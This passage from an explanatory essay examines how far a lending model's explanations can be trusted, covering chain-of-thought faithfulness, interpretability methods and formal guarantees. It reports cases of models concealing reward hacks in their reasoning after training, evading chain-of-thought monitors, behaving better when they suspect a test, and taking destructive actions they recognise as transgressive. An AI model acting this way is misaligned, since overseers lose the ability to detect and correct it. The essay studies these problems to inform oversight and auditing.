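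Applying the method to a 50-sentence transcript, with 100 continuations per sentence, takes 5,000 runs, so Macar and colleagues consider it more suitable for later analysis than for live monitoring. Comparing two versions of a loan file takes only a few hundred runs.

### Can a reader predict related decisions?

Another test checks whether the account supports correct predictions, regardless of how the model produced it. A reader sees the decision and the explanation, then predicts what the model will decide in related cases. The analyst runs those cases and counts the correct predictions. For example, "Denied: high debt combined with a missed payment" suggests that the model would approve our applicant if she had only one of those problems. That prediction would be correct if the model behaves like Rule A, but not if it behaves like Rule B.

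The test needs a comparison group who see the decision but not the explanation. If they correctly predict the model's decisions in 80% of related cases because most are obvious, and readers with the explanation predict 82%, the explanation has added very little. The related cases must also vary the factors that the explanation might have left out. If everyone in those cases has the same religion, readers could predict every decision correctly without discovering that religion affects the model's decisions.

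A lender could ask the model what our applicant would need to change. Arcuschin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Mayne and colleagues, which found that language models can't reliably write minimal counterfactuals for their own decisions. The models either change more than necessary or don't change enough to alter the output. The lender should therefore test the suggested change on the model before passing it on to the applicant.

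### How training can remove the admissions

A model's account of its decisions may become less informative after further training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), published by Google in October, gives an example. During one training run, a penalty for "reward hacks" (shortcuts that score well without doing the task as intended) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

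Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results, which *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes. The run was small and didn't contribute to any production model.

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Open discussion of shortcuts (hacking-related terms in the reasoning) | Fell by 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with shortcuts | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

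Anyone who monitored the run by counting suspicious words would have concluded that the problem was shrinking when it was growing. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46.

In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, the model discussed shortcuts at about the same rate throughout. This supports Google's view that the penalty caused the decline, although one pair of runs can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

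Suppose a lender finds that its model sometimes mentions religion in its reasoning, and trains the model to stop. The model might learn to ignore religion, or it might only learn not to write about it. An auditor can't tell which happened by checking the reasoning afterwards, but can by running paired files that differ only in the applicant's religion. The auditor should also ask whether the developer rewarded or penalised the content of the reasoning during training.

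Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI report in *Monitoring Monitorability* that monitoring chains of thought has proved effective for detecting misbehaviour, but may be fragile when training procedures or data change, or as models grow.

### Is reasoning more informative when the task is hard?

Defenders of chain-of-thought monitoring reply that much of this evidence comes from easy tasks. A model can do only a limited amount of computation before it writes the next token. If a problem takes more steps than that allows, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them later. Its answer then depends on the written reasoning, whereas an easy decision needn't depend on the justification the model writes for it.

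Some evidence supports this. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes an experiment in which models had to solve difficult science problems while disguising their reasoning as work on another subject. Two Gemini models couldn't evade a monitor without becoming significantly less accurate. Consistent with this, Xu and colleagues found that editing the reasoning had little effect on answers to questions that the models could answer without it.

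However, this argument does not establish enough for a lender. Arcuschin and colleagues point out that reasoning can be necessary for a task and still omit information that the model uses. The gradual effect of the professor's opinion is an example. A hint can also make a hard question easy, because the model can adopt the suggested answer without solving the problem. Reasoning is then unnecessary in the cases where it would be most useful to a monitor.

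Newer models may also weaken the premise. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what its chain of thought contains. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth", which lets it operate outside the usual sequence of reasoning steps. Anyone assessing a model can infer less from a task's difficulty if the model can do more of the work without writing it down.

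Many decisions about people are easy enough that a model can make them without writing out its reasoning. For example, it can deny a loan after reading the applicant's file, and applying Rule A takes one step. A lender can check whether its decisions are this easy by comparing the model's accuracy with and without a chain of thought. If the accuracy is about the same, the hard-task argument gives the lender no reason to trust the reasoning on file. If accuracy falls sharply without the chain of thought, the steps in the reasoning probably matter, but the lender still has to vary the applicant's religion, sex and name to find out whether those also affect the decision.

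## Do explanations drawn from a model's internals give stronger grounds?

A lender that can't rely on its model's written explanations might examine the model's internal computations instead. A neural network's weights are the numbers set during training, and its activations are the numbers it calculates from those weights for a given input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal mechanisms.

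Explanations drawn from a model's internals are attractive for assurance because they use evidence about the model itself. LIME's coefficients belong to a surrogate model, but an activation recorded while the original model processes our applicant's file is part of the computation that led to her denial. However, an activation is only a number that someone has to interpret, and an analyst who records it perfectly can still be wrong to label it "missed payment".

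The main methods support different claims, and different results would count against them.

| Method | What the analyst measures | Intervention | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | How much the model draws on each part of the input at one step | None | Removing the top-weighted word makes the model more confident |
| Probe | How well a small classifier can read a property from the activations | None | The probe does about as well on an untrained network |
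| Activation patching | The output after one component's activation changes | Replace the activation with one from another input | The output stays the same |
| Sparse autoencoder features | Which labelled features are active | Often none, sometimes strengthening or removing a feature | The features misrepresent the activations, or changing them has no effect |
| Circuit | The output of one part of the network by itself | Delete everything else | The part and the whole give different outputs |

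### Attention weights

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, process text by repeatedly mixing information from different words, in proportions called attention weights. These weights are never negative, so a map of them shows which words the model used but not whether a word counted for or against the answer.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often attention maps mislead. They removed the feature with the largest weight and checked whether the model became less confident in its answer, as a reader of the map would expect. With raw attention, confidence rose instead in 31% of cases for simpler attention models and 45% for transformers. With random weights, it rose in 43% and 47% of cases, so for transformers the attention map was barely better than chance. *Every Explanation Is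 a Simplification* gives the range for raw attention across models and datasets as 28% to 48%.

The test is a little unfair to attention, because attention weights don't show the direction of a feature's effect. Raw attention did find words that mattered. Its comprehensiveness, the drop in the model's score when the highlighted features are removed, was 0.136 for transformers, compared with 0.028 for random weights. Multiplying attention by its gradient, which supplies a direction, cut the failures to 7% for the simpler models but only to 29% for transformers. These models were small by current standards, and the rates may differ for newer ones.

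### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that an analyst trains to predict a property, such as an applicant's religion, from the model's activations. If it predicts well for new applicants, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. In the earlier example of two flags that are always equal, the model uses only flag 1, yet a probe for flag 2 would be right every time.

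Much of a probe's accuracy can also come from what the probe itself learns. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, reports that probes reached 94% accuracy on a trained language model and 84% on one with random weights. The random model had learned nothing, but its activations still contained a scrambled version of the text, which the probe learned to unscramble. Most of the 94% is therefore not evidence of anything the trained model had learned.

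A successful probe for religion gives an auditor good reason to run paired files that differ only in religion. A failed probe doesn't rule out that the model uses religion, since the information may be present in a form the probe can't detect.

### Activation patching

Patching tests whether a component affects the output. In an invented example, a network with four internal units computes the score 0.5u₁ + 0.2u₂ + 0.2u₃ and denies anyone who scores above 0.5. Unit 1 equals 1 only if an applicant has both flags. Unit 2 copies the missed-payment flag, and unit 3 copies the high-debt flag. Unit 4 also copies the missed-payment flag but has no connection to the output. An applicant with both flags scores 0.9 and one with a single flag scores 0.2, so the network applies Rule A.

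The experiment has three steps:

1. Run our applicant's file. The score is 0.9, a denial.
2. Clear the missed payment, run the file again and record every unit. The score is 0.2, an approval.
3. Run the original file once more, but overwrite one unit with its value from step 2. Repeat for each unit.

| Unit | Original value | Value from step 2 | Score after patching | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
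| 1 (both flags) | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | Approve |
| 2 (missed payment) | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | Deny |
| 3 (high debt) | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | Deny |
| 4 (missed payment, unconnected) | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | Deny |

Clearing the missed payment lowers the score by 0.7, and unit 1 accounts for 0.5 of that. Unit 1 is also the only unit whose replacement reverses the decision. A probe would read the missed payment perfectly from unit 4, but patching shows that unit 4 has no effect on the score.

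Patching can miss a component that matters. Suppose the network had a second copy of unit 1, also with a weight of 0.5. Our applicant would score 1.4. Patching either copy alone would lower her score to 0.9, and she would still be denied. An analyst who patched one unit at a time would conclude that neither copy mattered. Clearing one flag at a time under Rule B misleads in the same way.

Patching can also put the network into a state that no real input produces. After the patch to unit 1, units 2 and 3 indicate that both flags are present while unit 1 indicates that they aren't. This is the same objection as the one to independent sampling, applied to the model's internal states. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) recounts a dispute in which Makelov and colleagues warned that such interventions can activate "dormant pathways" and so misrepresent the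 mechanism. Defenders of the interventions replied that their explanations still allowed people to predict and control the model. That is a reasonable defence if control is the aim, but it doesn't establish how the model normally reaches its output.

### Sparse autoencoder features

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the model's activations from a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Software then labels each feature by summarising the texts that activate it.

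Explanations that use features from a second network lose part of the advantage of looking inside the model. That network only approximates the model's activations, so the analyst is again studying a surrogate.

The labels can score well even when the model has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models of many sizes and on copies with random weights. Earlier researchers had randomised weights in a similar way to test saliency maps. In many settings, the autoencoders scored similarly on the trained and random models, both for how well software could explain their features and for how well they reconstructed the activations. A feature that responds to legal vocabulary might therefore reflect only the presence of legal words in the input.

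*SAEBench* provides some evidence to the contrary. Its autoencoders did significantly better on trained models than on random ones by most measures that compare features with known labels, although their automated explanation scores were only slightly higher. So the features do seem to capture something the model learned in training, but a convincing explanation of a feature is poor evidence that it does.

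Labels can also change when the meaning of the input doesn't. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, reworded sentences and compared the 20 most active features before and after. For a GPT-2 autoencoder, replacing one word with a synonym left about 11 of the 20 in place, averaged over layers, and a full paraphrase left four or five. For Gemma 2 2B, a newer model, about 17 remained after a synonym swap and 14 after a paraphrase. In one example, the main features of a request concerned growing a pathogen. After a synonym swap, they concerned workplace culture, and a monitor that relied on them would have let the request through.

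Some of this instability comes from the model itself. GPT-2 changed its next-word prediction after 21% of the single-word swaps, and a faithful set of features should change when the model's computation does. The pathogen example is still a problem for anyone who wants to use feature labels as an alarm.

### Circuits

A circuit is a part of the network that reproduces some behaviour by itself, together with an account of what each piece does. It is the most ambitious kind of explanation here because it describes the steps between input and output.

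Méloux and colleagues asked whether the usual tests single out one such account. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then tested every possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. Each could be read as a series of logic gates in 535.8 ways on average, giving about 45,500 explanations, most of them incompatible.

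Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. They tried two ways to compute XOR, "at least one, but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first". To test each algorithm, they replaced an internal value with the one from a different input and checked whether the output changed as it would under that algorithm. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and the researchers found 159 places in the network where one or the other fitted.

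As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, presumably because this left fewer spare units. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Nobody can enumerate the circuits of a large language model, so multiple explanations may be less of a problem there, but Méloux and colleagues reasonably ask anyone who believes this to show why.

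All 85 circuits give the same output for every combination of inputs, so any of them could support a claim about what the network outputs. They differ in the steps in between, which matters for a claim about how the network reaches its output. Suppose a lender says that its model checks debt first and uses missed payments only when debt is high. A circuit that reproduces every decision doesn't prove this, because another circuit with the steps reversed might reproduce them too. A lender with thousands of valid circuits could also present the most flattering one, as it could with reference applicants. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring a causal justification for whatever a circuit leaves out. In their experiments, choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one candidate.

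### Changing behaviour from the inside

The best evidence for an explanation drawn from a model's internals is that it correctly predicts something new. For example, if a direction in the activations represents that the model is being tested, then removing that direction should change how the model behaves in tests.

*Balancing Rigor and Utility* describes an example involving Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed misaligned behaviour in 0% of cases in one evaluation. When researchers subtracted the direction associated with evaluation awareness from its activations, the rate rose to 8%. The finding had practical value because the ordinary test had given no cause for concern.

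The 8% rate after steering may differ from the rate in real use. Subtracting any large vector can disturb a model, so the result needs to be compared with the effect of subtracting other vectors of the same size. If subtracting random ones left the rate at 0%, that would be strong evidence that this particular direction affects behaviour. Calling the direction "evaluation awareness" would still need separate support, for example from new situations that differ only in whether they look like tests.

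### What system cards conclude

Developers publish system cards to report how they tested a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was its first to use mechanistic interpretability for such testing. In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic still wrote that it had "experimented with" these methods, including sparse autoencoder features and attribution graphs (diagrams of how features influence one another and the output).

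For Claude Mythos Preview in April, the company used features with labels such as "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing", according to the notes *White-Box Interpretability*. In May, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that doesn't use a list of features. One language model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. A good reconstruction shows that the description carries information about the activation, but the description could still contain invented details.

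The June card for Claude Mythos 5 contains one of the strongest claims. Anthropic writes that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions and that interpretability analyses "indicate that it is aware that these actions are transgressive". This could mean that features associated with wrongdoing are active during the action, which is a claim about what information is present. It could also mean that the model's recognition of wrongdoing influences what it does, which only an intervention could establish. Readers will probably take "aware" in the second sense.

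*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes and criticises a numerical scale used in the November card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each test transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readouts "connect the state to a concrete choice" by the model. For evaluation awareness, 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored at least 6, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

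The score records a judge's reading of the evidence, and the model might have made the same choice even if it had not suspected a test. The 43% figure therefore does not show how many tests would have gone differently without that suspicion. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much evaluation awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Steering experiments like the one on Sonnet 4.5 could provide one.

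Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 sensibly places its analysis of internals under the heading "Reliability of this alignment assessment". Signs that a model recognises tests are a good reason to trust its test results less, even if nobody can say exactly what the signs mean. Using the absence of such signs to show that a model is safe would require much more confidence in the tools.

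### Proofs built on a mechanism

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations of models' internals to prove facts about the models' performance. They trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. By studying one of them, they found that it attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copies whatever it attends to.

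This account held for all 151 networks. It also implied that the order of the numbers shouldn't matter. When the researchers zeroed out the position-dependent part of the attention calculation, average accuracy barely changed, from 99.92% to 99.93%.

They then used the explanation to prove a lower bound on each network's accuracy. The obvious way to do this is to run the network on all 64⁴ inputs, nearly 17 million. A shorter proof uses the explanation to cover many inputs at once and assumes the worst case wherever the explanation is incomplete. For instance, one proof checks only inputs with at most three different numbers and derives a bound for the rest.

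| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy (average) | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | about 2⁴⁷ |
| Split the network into three paths and check the simpler inputs | 95.3% | about 2²⁵ |
| Use more of the explanation to check fewer cases | 70.2% | about 2²¹ |
| Also replace two of the paths with simple approximations | 61.0% | about 2²¹ |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The other proofs show how leaving something out of the explanation weakens the guarantee. Small errors in different parts of the network mostly cancel in practice, but a proof has to allow for all of them adding up. In one version with a cruder treatment of these errors, the guarantee fell to about 0.0003%.

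A mistaken explanation therefore weakens the guarantee without making it false. For this reason, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends such proofs as a test of an explanation's accuracy and simplicity. The proofs also make it less troubling that incompatible explanations can fit the same model, since two of them can both yield valid bounds, and a user who needs only the bound can take the better one. Gross and colleagues note that the same approach works for any formally definable measure of performance. A lender would still have to state which applicants the guarantee covers, and a guarantee about average accuracy wouldn't explain our applicant's denial.

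The method has not scaled far. Later researchers obtained useful proofs for networks that do modular addition (clock arithmetic) and related group operations. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies having to write each proof by hand as the main obstacle, and proposes deriving proofs from crosscoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders.

Other guarantees concern small changes to the input. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that a mechanism found on one input persists for similar inputs, in an artificial transformer of up to four layers. Ladner and Althoff studied real language models one layer at a time and proved limits on how far an autoencoder's reconstruction can differ from the model's activations when synonyms are substituted into the input. Retraining the GPT-2 autoencoder for this test cut the limit by about 90%, but only two or three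 of its top 20 features provably survived the substitutions.

Another result doesn't depend on a human-readable account. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) calculates how a network's weights transform a whole distribution of inputs, and estimates the average output better than running the network on random samples, which is the standard method and hard to beat. However, the networks have random weights. The paper conjectures that similar methods could also match any estimate for trained networks, such as how often one chess program would beat another, if the analyst also knows how training produced the weights.

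## What can be guaranteed about an explanation, and at what cost?

A lender can back an explanation with a guarantee in three ways. It can use a solver to prove that the stated reasons determine the decision, run random tests to bound how often the decision would change, or replace its model with one that people can read and that needs no separate explanation. These guarantees cover different claims, and they require more computing time, narrower claims or sometimes a loss of accuracy.

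### Sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations

A sufficient reason is a smallest set of the applicant's feature values that fixes the decision whatever the other features are. A contrastive explanation is a smallest set of features that could change the decision if they alone were free to vary. If f is the model and x is the applicant's file, then:

- S is sufficient if f(y) = f(x) for every possible file y that agrees with x on S.
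- C is contrastive if f(y) ≠ f(x) for at least one possible file y that agrees with x on everything outside C.

"Smallest" means that no feature can be dropped from the set, though another set may be shorter. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which features 2 and 3 together are a sufficient reason and feature 1 alone is another.

Rule A denies only applicants with both high debt and a missed payment, while Rule B denies applicants with either. Our applicant has both.

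| | Sufficient reasons | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Rule A | {high debt, missed payment} | {high debt} and {missed payment} |
| Rule B | {high debt} and {missed payment} | {high debt, missed payment} |

The sufficient reasons for one rule are the contrastive explanations for the other, and vice versa. This follows from a general relationship between the two kinds of explanation. A sufficient reason must share a feature with every contrastive explanation, because otherwise someone could change the decision without touching the values that are supposed to fix it. Létoffé and colleagues explain that the sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal sets of features that overlap with every contrastive explanation, and that the reverse also holds. A complete list of either kind therefore determines the other.

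A single item from the list can still mislead. Under Rule B, "high debt" is a provably sufficient reason for the denial, but the applicant needs the contrastive explanation to learn that she has to clear both flags.

### Freeing one feature at a time

Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, describe the standard way to find a sufficient reason:

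1. Fix every feature at the applicant's value.
2. Free one feature, so that it can take any value in its range.
3. Ask a solver whether any values of the free features would change the decision.
4. If none would, leave the feature free. Otherwise, fix it again.
5. Do the same for each remaining feature. Those still fixed at the end form a sufficient reason.

One pass is enough because freeing more features can only add ways for the decision to change, so a feature that had to stay fixed at an early step will still be necessary at the end.

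Under Rule A, freeing either flag could turn the denial into an approval, so both stay fixed. Under Rule B, if the program starts by freeing debt, the missed payment still guarantees a denial, so debt stays free. Freeing the missed payment as well would allow an approval, so the program fixes it again and returns {missed payment}. If the program starts with the missed payment instead, it returns {high debt}. Both answers come with a proof, and a lender that chooses the order can choose which one the applicant sees.

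The solver works on a description of the model as equations and conditions, so it doesn't need to run the model on every possible file. Many neural networks use neurons that output a weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero if it isn't. A yes-or-no variable can record which case applies, and everything else is linear arithmetic. For an ensemble of decision trees, each path becomes an if-then statement. The solver then searches for values that satisfy the description and produce a different decision. If it proves there are none, the result holds for every file the description allows. The lender must still show that the description matches the software it uses.

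### How large a model can a solver handle?

Cooper and Amgoud (2024) note in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* that testing whether a set is sufficient is co-NP-complete. All known methods take exponential time in the worst case, and the procedure above needs one such test per feature.

Gomes and colleagues save time by first calculating rough limits on the model's outputs. In their example, a small network gives class 1 a score of 1.4 and class 2 a score of 0.4. When the second input is free to vary, interval arithmetic shows that class 1 scores at least 1.1 and class 2 at most 1.0. The network must therefore still predict class 1, so the program can free that input without calling the solver. When only the first input is free, the limits are 0.2 to 1.4 for class 1 and −0.3 to 0.9 for class 2. These ranges overlap, so the program has to call the solver.

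The networks had 3 to 8 layers of 3 to 16 neurons each. For 20 images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels, and a network with 6 layers of 8 neurons, the shortcut reduced the total time from 153 minutes to 42. The solver took only 0.13 seconds of that, and nearly all the rest went on calculating limits and preparing the equations.

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, shrink the network instead. They merge neurons that behave alike and track the largest error this could cause, so that any reason proved sufficient for the small network is also sufficient for the original. If they can't determine from the small network whether a reason is sufficient, they split some merged neurons and try again. They compared the average time per image with and without merging, and checked how many of the rules found by Anchors were sufficient.

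| Images | Proof on the full network | Proof with merging | Anchors rules that were sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 3.5 minutes | 2.0 minutes | 25% |
| Small photographs | 31 minutes | 20 minutes | 3% |
| Traffic signs | 392 minutes | 171 minutes | 17% |

Anchors took about a second or less per image. The method guarantees only that a rule will hold for most inputs drawn from a chosen distribution, so an anchor can fail this test without violating that guarantee. But anyone who assumed that an anchor determined the decision for every input would usually have been wrong here.

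FAME frees many features at once, which takes some care. Under Rule B, freeing either flag alone leaves the denial in place, but freeing both doesn't, so a program can't test features separately and then free all those that passed. Boumazouza and colleagues instead calculate the most that each feature j could add to the lead of a rival class i over the predicted class. If bᵢ is a limit on that lead before any features are free, and cᵢⱼ is the most that freeing feature j could add, then a batch is safe to free when

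bᵢ + Σ cᵢⱼ ≤ 0 for every rival class i,

where the sum runs over the features in the batch. If the rival starts at −1 and three features could add 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, the program can free the first two but not all three.

On one traffic-sign network, FAME found a provably sufficient set of 322 features in 7.4 seconds, while the previous leading method took 185 seconds to find one of 338. On another traffic-sign network, FAME's sets were larger, averaging 333 features compared with 313 for the older method. Boumazouza and colleagues also obtained what they believe are the first formal explanations for a small residual network, a deeper type of image classifier, trained on small photographs. This was the state of the art in March 2026, and these networks are far smaller than language models.

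These image proofs also cover only small changes. In the FAME experiments, a free pixel could change by at most 0.05 for digits and 0.01 for traffic signs. If no combination of such changes alters the prediction, the empty set is a sufficient reason, so the explanation contains no pixels. A guarantee limited to small changes is of little use for a yes-or-no feature, which can't change by 0.05. A lender that says "anyone with high debt and a missed payment would be denied" has to let the other features vary over their full ranges.

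### Long reasons and narrow margins

Sufficient reasons for images are too long to read. With a final step to remove unnecessary pixels, FAME's averaged between 114 and 333 features.

Models of tabular data give better results. In *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026) explained boosted trees and let the free features take any value. On a census dataset with 14 features, the average reason contained 4.9 features for one class and 7.4 for the other. On an email dataset with 57 features, the averages were 13.3 and 12.5. Seven conditions are still a lot for a denial letter, but a reviewer could check them.

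A proven reason can also cover people for whom the model's confidence in its prediction is low. Chagas and colleagues define a reason's minimum confidence as the model's lowest confidence in the predicted class across the inputs the reason covers. For one person in the census data, the model's confidence was 0.98, but the five values that fixed the prediction guaranteed a confidence of only 0.51. A different reason with six values guaranteed 0.89.

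The pattern was similar across the dataset. For that class, the model's average confidence was 0.87, and the average reason guaranteed a confidence of 0.58. Requiring more confidence raised the average guarantee to 0.79 and lengthened the average reason from 4.9 features to 5.6. The proof holds even when the margin is narrow, because the decision is the same for everyone it covers. But if the lender retrains its model slightly, decisions about the people closest to the threshold are the most likely to change, and the reason may no longer be sufficient.

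### Files that could not exist

A solver normally considers every combination of feature values, including impossible ones. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) points out that this makes sufficient reasons longer than necessary. It also makes contrastive explanations suspect, because they may depend on an input that no real person could have.

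In an example from Yu and colleagues, a model predicts high income, and the sufficient reason consists of education, marital status, occupation and relationship. Marital status can be dropped because the relationship is "husband" and every husband in the data is married. Yu and colleagues extract such rules from the training data, keep only those that hold there without exception, and report which ones each explanation used.

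They also found that SHAP, LIME and Anchors can look significantly more accurate when impossible inputs are excluded from the assessment. Some of the errors that formal tests find in these tools therefore involve inputs that would never occur.

However, a rule without exceptions in the training data may have exceptions later. Suppose everyone in the lender's records with a missed payment also has high debt. If the solver treats this as a law, the missed payment alone becomes a sufficient reason under Rule A, because every file the solver allows with a missed payment also has high debt. The proof is valid until someone applies with a missed payment and little debt, and Rule A approves them. Definitions such as "a husband is married" are much safer assumptions than patterns in past applications.

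Ruling out impossible files creates another problem, similar to the one with conditional sampling in SHAP. Cooper and Amgoud describe a model that uses only feature 1, with data in which feature 1 is always 0 when feature 2 is 0. For an input where both are 0, the value of feature 2 is a sufficient reason for the model's output, although the model never uses feature 2.

A single decision can have very many sufficient reasons. Suppose a model uses only one feature, which equals 1 exactly when at least 10 of 20 other features equal 1. If all 21 features are 1, any 10 of the 20 determine the output. That gives 184,756 sufficient reasons in addition to the one feature the model uses.

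Cooper and Amgoud propose keeping a reason only if no other reason covers all the same possible inputs and more. In this example, only the single feature remains. This rule makes explanations considerably harder to compute, and it doesn't always identify the feature the model uses. If two flags are always equal, they cover the same people, so the rule can't eliminate either in favor of the other.

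### Corrected SHAP scores

A list of sufficient reasons doesn't rank the features. Létoffé and colleagues therefore combine it with the Shapley formula. Ordinary SHAP gives a set of known features the model's expected output as its value. The corrected version uses

v(S) = 1 if S is sufficient, and 0 otherwise.

The Shapley formula then divides the total of 1 among the features. A feature gets zero exactly when it belongs to no sufficient reason, so these scores avoid the counterexamples in which SHAP gave zero to the feature that decided the output. The scores also don't depend on the numbers used to label the classes.

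The corrected scores are the same for both of our lending rules. Under Rule A, only the two flags together have a value of 1. Under Rule B, either flag alone has a value of 1, and so do both together. Each flag scores 1/2 under both rules. Any method that divides one unit equally between features with symmetrical roles gives these same scores. The lists of sufficient reasons differ between the rules, but turning them into scores loses that difference.

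In practice, the scores also lose some of the certainty they were meant to provide. The tool nuSHAP, introduced in *The Explanation Game* (2025), estimates the Shapley average by sampling. For complex models, it also checks sufficiency only on a sample of inputs, so "sufficient" means that the sample contains no counterexample. This can be a very weak test if the sample is the training data. For example, if no other row contains an applicant's exact income, income alone would count as sufficient even if the model ignored it, because there would be no other row to compare with hers.

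Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five features according to nuSHAP and SHAP on eleven datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the highest ranks. They report "essentially no correlation" between the tools, but the average overlap ranged from 0 for images of digits to 0.84 for a small dataset about irises. A low overlap also does not show that SHAP computed its own quantity badly, since the two tools measure different things.

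Corrected SHAP scores also give no more credit to a set of features that rules out nearly every counterexample than to one that rules out none. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva, 2025) gives such sets partial credit. In one example, a model has three features, and any two of the input's three values are enough to fix the output, so the corrected SHAP scores are 1/3 each. There are seven nearest counterexamples: one changes features 1 and 2, four change features 1 and 3, and two change features 2 and 3. Dividing the credit for each counterexample equally between the features it changes gives 36% to feature 1, 21% to feature 2 and 43% to feature 3.

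For decision trees, these scores take only polynomial time to compute. But they depend on how many values each feature can take. In this example, features 1 and 3 have three possible values and feature 2 has two, which allows more counterexamples that change features 1 and 3. A lender could raise a feature's score by recording that feature in finer categories, without changing any decisions.

### A certificate from random tests

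When a model is too large for a solver, a lender can still run it many times. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, use repeated runs to test explanations that name a set of features. They keep the named features, mask the others by setting them to zero, and record the model's prediction. They then restore up to r of the masked features at random and check whether the prediction stays the same. The explanation's stability rate is the share of these additions that leave the prediction unchanged.

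An example in the paper shows why someone might want this test. LIME identified the parts of a photograph that led an image model to recognise a loggerhead sea turtle. With three more parts restored, the model recognised a coral reef instead.

The number of tests required depends on the error ε and the probability of failure δ that the analyst will accept. To estimate the stability rate to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the analyst needs

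N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

With both set to 0.05, the analyst needs 738 tests. If the prediction holds in 90% of them, the analyst can report a stability rate between 85% and 95%.

Fewer tests are enough to show that changes are rare, provided that none occur. If the true rate of change were above ε, the probability of N successes in a row would be less than (1 − ε)ᴺ. Setting this to at most δ gives

N ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − ε),

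or 59 tests with the same settings, as for an anchor. Neither number depends on the size of the model or the number of features. Reducing ε to 0.01 raises them to 18,445 and 299.

A lender that issues many certificates needs to allow for explanations that pass by chance. An explanation that isn't stable enough has up to a 5% chance of passing all 59 tests, so about 50 out of 1,000 such explanations could pass. To be 95% confident that none of the 1,000 passes wrongly, the lender would need 194 tests for each. The extra testing is a modest burden if each query takes few resources.

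Jin and colleagues report that earlier certificates of this kind required a smoothed model, which averages the original model's predictions over many randomly masked copies of the input. The guarantee applied to the smoothed model, which was often less accurate. The new method tests the original model directly. Jin and colleagues still find that a little smoothing can make explanations more stable with a small loss of accuracy. However, a lender that uses smoothing must also make its decisions with the smoothed model.

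### What the random tests leave out

The bound holds only for the distribution the analyst samples from. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 parts of an image and the analyst restores up to three. There are 166,751 ways to do this, and the method samples each with equal probability. About 97% of them restore exactly three parts, while only 0.06% restore exactly one. A set of 59 tests will therefore probably not include any case in which only one part is restored. An analyst who cares about those cases should test all 100 of them.

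Even after 59 successes, up to 5% of the additions, or more than 8,000, could still change the prediction. The method therefore can't prove that an explanation is sufficient, but it can show that frequent failures are very unlikely.

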